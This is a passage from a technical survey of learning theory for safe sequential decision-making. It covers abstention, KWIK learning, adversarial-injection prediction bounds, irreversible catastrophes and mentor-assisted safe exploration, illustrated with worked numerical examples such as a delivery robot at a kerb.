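Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original DAgger method. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random. The teacher's share of turns shrinks over training, but it labels every turn. A student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 22.9% for one trained only on the teacher's own trajectories. They also measured the shift directly. Under ordinary imitation, the student's divergence from the teacher on states the student had reached fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose slowly to 0.126. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10. These gains come from a setting where the agent can undo mistakes, since it edits a copy of the code and can revert a bad edit.

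### When abstention helps

Unlike the learners above, a system that can abstain does not have to act in every state. In Rajaraman and colleagues' worst-case task, mistakes occur only in states that the demonstrations missed. If the expert remains on call in deployment and the system hands over control in every such state, it never makes a mistake, and it needs at most (4/9) · |S|T/m handovers per deployment on average. With 1,000 states (|S|), 100 steps (T) and 10,000 demonstrations (m), that is fewer than five.

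This works because the system can look up whether a state is on its list. A robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so it has to judge which differences matter, and a guarantee that holds on the expert's states does not cover that judgement. An example with three states, Pavement, Kerb and Wreck, shows how severe the resulting failure can be.

The robot stays on the pavement if it drives on and ends up on the kerb if it turns. From the kerb, reversing returns it to the pavement, but any other action wrecks it permanently. The robot acts whenever its confidence is at least 0.90.

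| State | Share of the expert's data | Right action | Robot's action | Robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 100% | Drive on | Drives on, but turns by mistake 1 time in 1,000 | 0.99 |
| Kerb | 0% | Reverse | Drives on | 0.97 |
| Wreck | 0% | None | None | None |

The owner checks the robot on 500 of the expert's decisions. The most likely result is no errors, which gives a selective risk of zero at 100% coverage. In deployment, one wrong turn puts the robot on the kerb, where it is confident enough to drive on and wrecks itself at the next step. The risk of this over 100 steps is 9.4%. Even a robot that never made a wrong turn would be wrecked if a passer-by pushed it onto the kerb.

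Suppose we change the rejection rule so that the robot hands over to an operator when it is on the kerb, and the operator always reverses. The trajectory risk falls from 9.4% to zero. But the new rule has the same coverage and selective risk as the old one on the expert's data, so no test on those data can show which robot is safe.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error strategy would abstain on the kerb if the version space includes both policies that keep driving there and policies that reverse. A confidence score is not based on such disagreement, and training only on the pavement does nothing to make the score drop on the kerb.

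If the kerb were too steep for even the operator to get the robot back, a handover after the slip would come too late. The rule would have to reject just before the slip, while the robot is still on the pavement, in a state where it is confident and right 99.9% of the time.

### How handovers change the distribution

Abstention also affects which states the system reaches. An operator who takes over a robot that has drifted towards the kerb starts from a position that an expert would have avoided. When the robot gets control back, it may be standing still at an odd angle, although every expert recording shows it moving straight ahead. Neither the expert's recordings nor trial runs of the robot alone contain many such states.

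The effect on risk can be large. Suppose the delivery robot abstains 100 times per deployment, each time in a separate handover, and its first decision after each handover has an error rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. Its other 800 decisions still have an error rate of 1 in 1,000. If errors are independent and every error is catastrophic, the trajectory risk rises from 59% to 84%. Coverage stays at 90%, and the results of tests on the expert's states don't change.

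Liu and colleagues take this into account when they train a learner. In their method, AdapMen, the expert takes over wherever the learner's action would cost more than a threshold p in the long run, and the learner trains on the resulting interventions. The data thus come from states that the pair visits together. If the expert intervenes in a fraction q of those states, and the learner's error rate on the stored interventions is ε, its extra cost when it later acts alone is at most

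pT + qεT²

With T = 100, ε = 0.001, p = 0.005 and q = 5%, the total is 1 unit instead of 10. A higher threshold lets more small errors through but requires fewer interventions. Liu and colleagues show that, with a good choice of p, the total grows only in proportion to T, up to logarithmic factors, if the long-run loss from the learner's actions is usually close to ε and very rarely much larger. Catastrophes violate that condition. If one state in 1,000 carries a loss of 100 units, those states alone bring the average loss to 0.1, which is 100 times ε.

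A guarantee for a system that abstains therefore has to cover the states that the policy, the rejection rule and the fallback produce together. This is a problem for methods such as Rejectron, which needs a sample of unlabelled inputs from deployment. If the algorithm uses that sample to reject more states, the system hands over to the fallback in new places and then meets different inputs, which the old sample no longer represents. SeqRejectron, a method for certifying whole trajectories, and conformal corrections for "feedback covariate shift" are two attempts to deal with this loop.

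## Is a guarantee for every possible input sequence enough?

A guarantee that depends on the input distribution can fail when the system's own actions change that distribution. One response is to prove a guarantee that holds for every possible input sequence. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a form of learning with such a guarantee, called KWIK, designed for agents whose exploration affects which examples they see.

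### The KWIK protocol

The learner and its environment both know the hypothesis class H and two parameters, ε and δ. Here ε is the largest tolerable size of an error, not an error rate, and δ is a failure probability. A run goes as follows:

1. The environment picks a true function from H without telling the learner which one.
2. The environment picks any input it likes.
3. The learner either predicts the function's value for that input or answers "I don't know", which is an abstention.
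4. If the learner makes a prediction that is off by more than ε, the entire run counts as a failure.
5. If the learner abstains, it observes the true value, possibly with noise. Then the run returns to step 2.

The class is KWIK-learnable if some learner fails in at most a fraction δ of runs and abstains at most B(ε, δ) times in any run. Ideally, B grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H.

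Since δ covers the whole run, the risks of individual steps don't have to be added up. Suppose the delivery robot acts only on its predictions, and that abstentions and predictions within ε never lead to harm. A trajectory risk of 1% then requires δ = 0.01, however many decisions the robot makes.

### Answering only when all hypotheses agree

For a finite hypothesis class without noise, Li and colleagues give a simple method called the enumeration algorithm, which applies El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error strategy to one input at a time. The learner answers only when every hypothesis in the version space agrees. After each abstention, it observes the true value and deletes every hypothesis that predicted a different one.

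Their example is a bar where one patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present unless another, the peacemaker, is there to prevent it. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cas, there are six hypotheses. The table compares the enumeration algorithm with halving over four invented nights. Halving never abstains. It predicts what most surviving hypotheses predict, and in a tie it predicts a fight.

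| Night | Patrons present | Hypotheses predicting a fight / no fight | Enumeration | Halving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, Bob | 2 / 4 | Abstains | No fight (wrong) | Fight |
| 2 | Ann, Bob | 2 / 0 | Fight | Fight | Fight |
| 3 | Ann | 1 / 1 | Abstains | Fight (wrong) | No fight |
| 4 | Bob, Cas | 0 / 1 | No fight | No fight | No fight |

After the third night, the only remaining hypothesis is that Bob is the instigator and Cas the peacemaker. Enumeration has abstained twice and halving has made two mistakes.

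The two methods differ much more in the worst case. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, so enumeration abstains at most |H| − 1 times. Each mistake by halving removes at least half of the hypotheses, so halving makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. With ten patrons there are 90 hypotheses, so enumeration can abstain up to 89 times and halving can make up to 6 mistakes. With a million hypotheses, the limits are 999,999 abstentions and 19 mistakes.

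This argument doesn't depend on an input distribution because it is based on the number of hypotheses rather than the number of inputs. The environment can control when the learner abstains, but every abstention eliminates a hypothesis. The argument holds whether an opponent, chance or the learner's own last action produced the input.

### What the guarantee costs

The number of abstentions can be very large even for simple rules. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give an example in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* where the inputs are strings of n binary digits and exactly one string is positive. A learner that must never make a mistake has to abstain on every new string until the positive one appears, which can take 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions, or more than a million for 20 digits. A learner that answers "negative" until proved wrong makes one mistake.

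For infinite classes, there may be no limit on the number of abstentions. Suppose the robot can climb any slope up to some unknown steepness. The environment can always choose a slope between the steepest the robot knows it can climb and the shallowest it knows it can't, so the robot has to abstain every time. Predicting instead of abstaining doesn't help, because the environment can also force an unlimited number of mistakes. The Littlestone dimension of this class, which is the smallest mistake bound a learner can guarantee on every sequence, is infinite.

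Noise adds to the cost. To estimate the probability of a single event to within ε, Li and colleagues' algorithm abstains

B(ε, δ) = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

times. At 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 abstentions for an accuracy of one percentage point and 1.8 million for a tenth of a point. A robot that learns its transition probabilities in this way has to repeat the process for every combination of state, action and next state.

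The learner also has to find out the correct answer after each abstention. The bar owner can wait to see whether a fight breaks out, but a robot that stops at a kerb does not find out what would have happened if it had driven on. So someone who knows the answer, such as a mentor, has to supply it.

Finally, KWIK's accuracy guarantee assumes realizability. Suppose that Ann and Cas also fight whenever they meet without Bob, which none of the six hypotheses allows. The first four nights would go as before, and the learner would then predict a peaceful night for Ann and Cas. This prediction would be wrong, and the learner might repeat the error indefinitely because the protocol guarantees feedback only after abstentions.

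Li and colleagues left learning without realizability as an open problem. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relaxed the assumption by allowing even the best available hypothesis to have some error. Efficient learners of this kind still lead to efficient reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. But Szita and Szepesvári found that learning can become substantially slower, even on simple problems.

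### Why "I don't know" can mean "try it"

Reinforcement learning researchers have mainly used KWIK to direct exploration. Li and colleagues describe an agent looking for the cheapest of three routes. The cost of each stretch of road depends on known features and unknown weights. The agent first takes the middle route, which costs 13. Some weights that fit this experience perfectly predict a cost of 14 for the top route, so an agent that relies on them will always take the middle route. A KWIK agent recognizes that its data do not determine the cost of some stretches of the top route. It provisionally assumes that those stretches cost nothing, tries the route and finds that it costs 12.

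Li and colleagues call this assumption safe, and in their example it is, since a wrong guess leads to one expensive trip. The general method works the same way. As Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison explain in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, the agent replaces each "I don't know" about the result of an action with an imaginary state that gives the highest possible reward forever. Its planning therefore favours whatever it knows least about. A delivery robot built this way would choose an untested kerb over places it already knew.

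In this scheme, the agent's model of the world can abstain from predicting, but the agent always acts. When the model abstains, the agent gets the missing answer by trying the action. The resulting theorem limits the number of steps on which the agent's policy is noticeably worse than the best one, but not how bad any of those steps can be, so the guarantee allows a fatal one.

Walsh and colleagues instead describe learners that assume an untested action will fail and rely on a teacher's demonstrations to correct them when they are too pessimistic. Without a teacher, such an agent could miss much of what it needs to learn. Whether an abstention leads to caution or exploration depends on the planner that receives it, not on the KWIK bound.

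### Allowing a few mistakes

If a small number of mistakes is acceptable, the number of abstentions falls steeply. Sayedi and colleagues prove that a learner allowed k mistakes needs at most

(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

abstentions. For a class of a million hypotheses, the limits are:

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

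The first row is enumeration and the last is halving. With one mistake allowed, the learner predicts what the majority of hypotheses predict if fewer than 1,000 disagree, and otherwise abstains. Each abstention removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. A mistake means the true hypothesis was in the minority, which leaves fewer than 1,000 candidates, so the learner can finish by enumeration with fewer than 1,000 further abstentions.

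Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to go up floor by floor, but with two, you can take large jumps until the first egg breaks and then use the second to check the floors skipped in the last jump.

The method decides when to risk its mistake by counting hypotheses, without regard to consequences. It will drive on if 999,001 hypotheses predict a clear path and 999 predict a drop ahead. Only the first row of the table rules out a catastrophic mistake.

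### Free abstention on inserted inputs

KWIK has to withstand an environment that makes every input as difficult as possible. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, studied a milder mixture. Some inputs are clean, meaning that they are independent draws from a fixed distribution. An adversary inserts others, as many as it likes. All labels are correct and realizability holds. The learner sees the true label after each round but never finds out which inputs were clean. Its total error is

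(mistakes on all inputs) + (abstentions on clean inputs)

so abstaining on an inserted input is free. Unlike Rejectron, the learner does not get a batch of test inputs in advance and has to decide on each one as it arrives.

The robot on its slopes makes no mistakes here if it abstains whenever the surviving hypotheses disagree. They can disagree on a clean slope only if it is closer to the robot's limit than any earlier clean slope on the same side. This becomes rare as clean slopes accumulate, so the expected number of abstentions on clean slopes is at most about 2 ln T over T steps, or about 14 over 1,000 steps. The adversary cannot increase that number, because each slope it inserts can only narrow the range where the hypotheses disagree.

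For many other classes, a learner that waits for agreement abstains far too often. Suppose the positive inputs form two separate intervals and clean inputs almost never fall in the second. The learner cannot rule out that a new input lies in the second interval, so it keeps abstaining. Goel and colleagues suggest predicting whenever the nearest labelled inputs on both sides have the same label. The learner then discovers a new interval or gap with each mistake, which limits the total number of mistakes. The number of abstentions on clean inputs again grows only with the logarithm of T.

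Their general algorithm also learns from mistakes. It assumes that the clean distribution is known, and measures its remaining uncertainty as the probability that the surviving hypotheses could label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way. For each input, the algorithm calculates how much of this probability would remain under each of the two labels. If at least 60% would remain under both, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more. Every mistake therefore reduces the probability by at least 40%, and clean inputs rarely cause an abstention. For a class of VC dimension d, the algorithm makes at most d² log T mistakes and 6d clean abstentions on average.

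In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved on this by combining the probabilities for all k in one weighted sum. For any β > 0, they prove

mistakes ≤ d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

expected clean abstentions ≤ 2T/β

Setting β = T gives at most two clean abstentions on average. For the robot's 1,000 steps and a class with d = 10, the limit on mistakes is then 240.

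### The price of not knowing the distribution

A robot's owner seldom knows the exact distribution of clean inputs. Goel and colleagues had guarantees without that knowledge only for special classes, such as those of VC dimension 1. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first bound for every class of finite VC dimension d, with total error on the order of d² · T^(3/4), up to logarithms. Concurrently, *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) reached T^(2/3) for straight-line boundaries in a plane and proved that no learner can beat √T in general, even at VC dimension 1. Blanchard and colleagues then closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for insertions that the adversary fixes in advance. The table leaves out constants and, where the distribution is unknown, logarithms.

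| Result | Clean distribution | Inserted inputs | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Known | May react to the learner | d² log T | d |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Known | May react to the learner | d log T | 2 |
| Yu and Blanchard | Unknown | Fixed in advance | T^(3/4) | d² · T^(3/4) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Unknown | Fixed in advance | T^α | d · T^(1−α) |

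In the last row, the user can choose any α with 0 ≤ α < 1. The best balance gives a total error of about √(dT). For d = 1 and a million steps, that is on the order of 1,000 errors, compared with about 32,000 for T^(3/4).

Edelman and Goel's proof shows why a learner that doesn't know the distribution makes so many errors. For example, T = 10,000 steps can be divided into 100 blocks of 100. Within each block, inputs are drawn at random from about 100 possibilities, one positive and the rest negative, and earlier blocks don't help identify the positive one. The adversary secretly makes one block clean and inserts the inputs in all the others. All blocks look alike, so an abstention has a 1 in 100 chance of falling in the clean block and counting as an error. A prediction about a new input also has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. Whatever the learner does, it makes about 0.01 errors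 per step on average, up to a constant factor, for a total on the order of √T.

### Bounded errors are still errors

These theorems limit how many mistakes a learner makes, but trajectory risk depends on whether it makes any. A thousand mistakes in a million steps is an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the same as the delivery robot's. As T grows, the rate keeps falling while the total number of mistakes keeps rising. A bound on the expected number of mistakes constrains trajectory risk only when it is below one, and for the robot even the bound with a known distribution is 240.

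Choosing a smaller α does not solve the problem. Blanchard and colleagues' lower bound implies that, for some class of VC dimension d and T of at least 32d, any learner that abstains on at most T/32 clean inputs in expectation can be forced to make at least d/32 mistakes on average. For d = 64, that is two mistakes per run. To do better, the learner would have to abstain on a substantial share of clean inputs.

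The examples that motivate this research differ in how much a mistake matters. Goel and colleagues mention a self-driving car that hands over to its driver in unfamiliar weather, where a wrong decision could be fatal. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch of a program comes next and starts on it early. A wrong guess wastes some computing time, so a limit on the total number of wrong guesses is what the designer needs.

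The two kinds of learner also get their information from different sources. KWIK learners get it from abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues have a version for cases in which the true label remains hidden after an abstention, which would suit the robot at the kerb. It achieves almost the same bounds, but it narrows down its hypotheses only after mistakes, so a robot wrecked by its first mistake would never get to learn from it.

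### Inputs fixed in advance and inputs that react

Several of these bounds assume an oblivious adversary, which chooses all its insertions before the run starts. An adaptive adversary can base each insertion on what has happened so far. Inputs can depend on earlier actions even without malice, as when a wrong turn puts the robot on the kerb and so changes its next input.

Blanchard and colleagues' proof for an unknown distribution shows what depends on the assumption. Their learner has a setting β, where a lower value means fewer mistakes and more abstentions. In a simplified version of the argument:

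1. Hold the inserted inputs fixed. The clean inputs are independent draws, so every order of them is equally probable.
2. In any given history, at most about d/β inputs would have made the learner abstain if they had come last.
3. After i clean inputs, the latest is equally likely to be any of the i. The chance that the learner abstains on it is therefore at most about d/(βi).

If the adversary reacts, a different order of clean inputs leads to different insertions. The third step then fails because there is no fixed history in which to reshuffle the clean inputs.

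The limit on mistakes does not use this argument and holds for every realizable sequence, including those that the learner's own actions produce. But the learner loses the limit on clean abstentions, so the robot may start to abstain on ordinary stretches of pavement. Its safety then depends on whether the fallback is safe.

Blanchard and colleagues recover a similar trade-off against adaptive adversaries for classes with finite reduction dimension. This dimension limits how many different version spaces a given number of labelled examples can produce on a fixed set of inputs. Linear classifiers meet the condition, but the bounds for linear classifiers with p features contain a factor of p⁵. For ten features, that factor is 100,000, which is 100 times the robot's number of steps. The theorem does not settle Yu and Blanchard's question of whether every class of finite VC dimension allows a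 comparable result.

Even if the answer is yes, the model would still be difficult to apply to a robot, because it assumes that clean inputs come from a fixed distribution whatever the learner does. That is reasonable for fog, which doesn't depend on how a car is driven. But almost every state in the robot's trajectory depends on its earlier actions, so hardly any of them qualify as clean. If all of them count as inserted, the guarantee still limits mistakes but not abstentions, so a robot that abstained at every step would satisfy it.

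## What changes when one error cannot be undone?

In most of learning theory, a thousand mistakes in a million steps would count as a success. The usual measure is regret, the total reward of a reference policy minus that of the learner. The usual goal is sublinear regret, meaning that regret divided by the horizon T goes to zero as T grows. A regret of √T meets this goal, even though total regret keeps growing.

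That goal makes sense if each mistake costs little and later steps can make up for it. If a single mistake can be a catastrophe, the total matters. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as

(mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over T steps) − (learner's chance of doing so)

where the mentor is a person or system that, when asked, shows the action it would take in the current state. They require subconstant regret, so this gap must itself go to zero as T grows. If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the gap is simply the learner's trajectory risk.

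A longer run can carry less total risk than a shorter one if the learner knows the run's length T in advance. When T is larger, the learner can be more careful from the first step, for example by asking for help in more situations. Risk still only accumulates within a single run, so subconstant regret refers to a comparison between separate deployments of different planned lengths.

### How the usual guarantees allow for catastrophe

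Many guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that no mistake is catastrophic. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, note that almost all exploration methods rely on ergodicity, the assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can eventually recover from every mistake. But a crashed robot helicopter cannot fly back to where it started, and most physical systems would likewise break long before they had explored much.

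Other guarantees assume that somebody resets the agent after each episode. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow linearly in T. Algorithms built for sublinear regret with resets usually explore at random, and in sufficiently general environments they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Other guarantees measure an agent only against what it can still achieve. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in a very broad class, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an agent in a trap meets this standard, since no policy could do better there.

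Cohen and colleagues also prove that pursuing this standard is dangerous. Unless some course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, such an agent must keep trying everything, because any neglected option might be better. With probability 1, every conceivable event then either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself, which they call incapacitation.

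An irreversible move can be harmless. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the word "irrecoverable" only for environments whose separate parts offer different long-run rewards. A robot that can never return to its old delivery area loses nothing if the new one is just as good.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

Plaut and colleagues use a small example, the Heaven or Hell problem, to show why some extra assumption is unavoidable. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no information about which is which.

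Suppose Heaven pays 1 per step, Hell pays 0, and the agent picks the left-hand action with probability p. If Heaven is on the left, the agent's expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1). If Heaven is on the right, it is p(T − 1). One of these is at least (T − 1)/2, so for T = 1,000 every agent has an expected regret of about 500 or more in at least one of the two worlds. The agent learns which side Heaven is on only after its first action, when it can no longer change where it ends up.

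If the agent had the option to stay put forever, it could avoid Hell by doing so, but it would never reach Heaven. Safe abstention is therefore enough if the only goal is to avoid catastrophe, but an agent that also has to be useful needs more information.

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) reports a similar limit for agents that must obey a safety constraint at every step. If such an agent does not know in advance which states each action might lead to, no safe algorithm can achieve sublinear regret.

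### Fatal steps that look harmless

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the consequences of a wrong choice are visible at once, but in many real traps they appear later. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and has a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. It needs 25 metres to stop. If it waits one second before braking, only 20 metres remain, and it will hit the pedestrian at about 9 metres per second even if it then brakes as hard as it can.

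Labeling each step by whether it caused a collision would mark the one-second delay as harmless and place the error about 1.4 seconds later, when the car was already braking as hard as it could. Labels based on an expert's actions would mark the delay as an error, but a one-step guarantee would give it the same weight as any other departure from the expert.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a safety violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. The designer lists the violations, and the agent must work out which states make them inevitable. Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation always follows within H\* steps of entering an irrecoverable state, so an agent that can predict that far ahead can avoid these states too. For a car, H\* depends on how long it takes to stop.

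They then calculate how large a penalty C the agent should receive for each step in violation, so that the best policy never takes an unsafe action:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H\* − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed 0.11 if violations follow within 10 steps, but about 23,000 if they can take 1,000 steps. The result also requires a model whose predicted set of next states always includes the true one.

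Medicine has traps with much longer delays between the error and its outcome. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) searches the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis for dead ends, which are states from which no later treatment can prevent death. The only recorded outcomes are recovery and death, so the method has to work backwards from them to find treatments that may have led to a dead end.

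Whether a step is safe can depend on what the agent does afterwards, so better labels would not fully solve the problem. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which two policies begin with the same action, but one gets the agent home with 80% probability and the other is certain to end in a trap. The shared action is therefore neither safe nor unsafe by itself. In another of their examples, the agent knows that one of two routes leads back but not which one, so setting out is unsafe even though a safe return policy certainly exists.

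### Local generalization

An agent that cannot afford to try an unfamiliar action needs some other way to learn about it. Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor and apply the answer to similar states. Write μₜ(s, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t if the agent takes action a in state s, and πᵐ(s) for the mentor's action in s. Local generalization is the assumption that, for all states s and s′,

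|μₜ(s, πᵐ(s)) − μₜ(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states and L is a constant. If L = 1 and the states are 0.01 apart, then taking the mentor's action for s′ in state s adds at most one percentage point of risk. For a mentor that always picks the safest action, the assumption follows from the more familiar Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the risk of each action can change from one state to the next.

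The kerb is a difficult case because a robot one centimetre from the edge and a robot one centimetre over it are in almost the same position, but the action that is right for one may wreck the other. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray carry very different cancer risks. They reply that the distance need not be physical, and that a good encoding of the situation would place two such cases far apart. The agent only needs to measure how far the current state is from those it has asked about, and does not have to know the encoding or L.

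This makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but the distance measure is hard to construct because it must separate safe states from dangerous ones that look similar. Plaut and colleagues compare such a measure to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which does not yet exist.

### Tiny risks can still make catastrophe almost certain

Local generalization and a mentor are not enough on their own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's number of questions is sublinear in T, its worst-case regret tends to 1 as T grows. This means that in the worst case, over a long enough run, the algorithm is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The result holds even if the states are independent, uniform draws from the interval between 0 and 1 and the algorithm knows L and the whole sequence of states in advance.

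The proof builds a bad environment for an algorithm that asks q questions:

1. Divide the interval into f equal regions. In each region, toss a coin to decide which of two actions is safe.
2. The safe action carries no risk. The risk of the other rises from zero at the region's edges to L/(2f) in the middle. Both actions are safe at the edges, so neighbouring regions can differ without violating local generalization.
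3. An answer about one region reveals nothing about the others. The algorithm therefore learns the safe action in at most q regions, and elsewhere it is wrong half the time on average.
4. Choose f much larger than q but much smaller than T, for example √(qT). Almost every region then goes without a question, and the algorithm's total risk grows in proportion to LT/f, which has no upper limit.

A wrong action has an average risk of L/(4f). If the questions fall in q different regions that receive an average share of the states, the chance of surviving all T steps is roughly

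exp(−(1 − q/f) · LT / (8f))

With T = 1,000,000, 10,000 questions and L = 1, the proof uses 100,000 regions. The algorithm spends about 900,000 steps in regions it hasn't asked about and is wrong on 450,000 of those steps, with an average risk of 2.5 in a million per wrong step. These risks add up to 1.125, so the algorithm has a 32% chance of surviving, compared with 100% for the mentor.

The next table extends the example to longer runs, with the number of questions growing as T^(2/3).

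| Steps | Questions | Regions | Highest risk at any step | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 5 in 1 million | 32% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 32 million | 1.6 in 100 million | 2% |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 10 billion | 5 in 100 billion | 0.0004% |

Each row has a lower risk per step than the row before it but a higher risk over the whole run. The system in the first row would satisfy a one-step guarantee of 1 in 100,000 in every state it could meet, so no change in the distribution of states could invalidate the guarantee, but the system would still probably cause a catastrophe.

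The chance of survival depends on the number of regions. With one region per step, even an algorithm that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of survival, because local generalization makes the risks in such narrow regions tiny. With 20,000 regions, the survival chance in the first row would drop to about 4%.

### A single exception can be enough

The environment in that proof is extremely irregular, but Plaut and colleagues show that a simple environment doesn't allow an algorithm to avoid mistakes altogether either. In their example, the states are again independent and uniform, and the mentor takes action 1 inside one interval and action 0 everywhere else. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of only 2. But the example drops local generalization, so any departure from the mentor's action can be immediately fatal.

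Suppose the interval is one of 100,000 regions, and the algorithm again has a million steps and 10,000 questions. It has at most a 10% chance of asking about the right region. If it doesn't, about ten states will still fall there, and taking action 0 in any of them is fatal. Trying action 1 in a region it hasn't asked about would be right in only about 1 of 90,000 cases. The algorithm therefore has about a 10% chance of surviving, and in the worst case that chance approaches zero as T grows.

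The local generalization assumption rules out this example because risk cannot jump from zero to one at the edge of a region. A simple policy class rules out the 100,000 coin tosses. Under both assumptions, an algorithm by Plaut and colleagues achieves subconstant regret while asking for help less and less often.

### Learning without a mentor

A mentor may be too expensive or simply absent. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has to manage alone but can always abstain. Their model is a contextual bandit, a repeated choice in which the agent sees an input before each decision and its actions have no effect on later inputs. At each of T steps:

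1. The agent receives an input x, described by n numbers. Inputs are independent draws from an unknown distribution.
2. It either abstains or commits, which means following a policy that somebody trained earlier.
3. If it abstains, it earns exactly zero and learns nothing about what committing would have earned.
4. If it commits, it observes a reward r(x) plus some random noise. The reward is never above 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

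The point x = 0 represents a completely familiar situation, and an input's distance from it, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar the input is. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing is beneficial at zero, so r(0) > 0, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Regret is the total shortfall in reward compared with an agent that commits exactly when r(x) is positive.

Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action at least once, which can lead to infinite expected regret here. Suppose r(x) = 1 − ‖x‖ and an input lies at distance R or more with probability 1/R, for every R ≥ 1. Half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2, so half the time the first commitment loses at most 1, but one time in 1,000 it loses at least 999. Each doubling of the distance halves the probability and roughly doubles the loss, so it adds about the same amount to the expected loss. The distance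 can double without limit, so the expected loss is infinite. Waiting a fixed number of steps before the first commitment does not help, because the next input is just as likely to be far away.

Caution cannot help an agent that has no safe inputs to learn from. Suppose every input lies at distance T, and committing always earns 1 in a good world and 1 − LT in a bad one. With T = 1,000 and L = 1, a single commitment in the bad world loses 999, and never committing in the good world forgoes 1,000. The agent cannot tell which world it is in until it commits, so its regret averages at least about 500 over the two. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, with a single large loss in place of a trap.

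### The trusted region

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm learns only from inputs that are familiar enough for a mistake to be affordable:

1. Draw a trusted region of radius ln T around zero, and abstain on every input outside it.
2. Divide the region into n-dimensional cubes with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. In each cube, track the average reward from commitments so far and a margin of error that shrinks as they accumulate.
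4. Commit unless the average, plus the margin, plus an allowance of L√n · w for differences within the cube, is below zero. Once it is, abstain in that cube from then on.

The algorithm is cautious about distance but willing to experiment within the trusted region, where it commits until the evidence shows that committing is harmful. For T = 1,000 the radius is 6.9, so with L = 1 no commitment has an expected loss of more than about 7. The expected regret is at most of the order of

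(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · Pr(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise. The last term covers rewards that the agent may miss by abstaining outside the region. For any fixed distribution of inputs, both terms grow more slowly than T, although the difference can be slight. Under the 1/R distribution, the agent stays out of about 14% of situations when T is 1,000 and still 7% when T is a million.

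The first term weakens quickly as n grows, because the agent has to test each cube separately. A region ten cubes wide contains ten cubes in one dimension and ten billion in ten dimensions. Larger cubes would reduce the number of tests but would mix good inputs with bad ones. The cube size that best balances these effects gives the figures below, which leave out constants, logarithms and the last term.

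| Dimensions n | Average regret per step over 1 million steps | Steps needed to bring it down to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 million |
| 2 | 0.03 | 100 million |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 0.32 | 10²⁴ |

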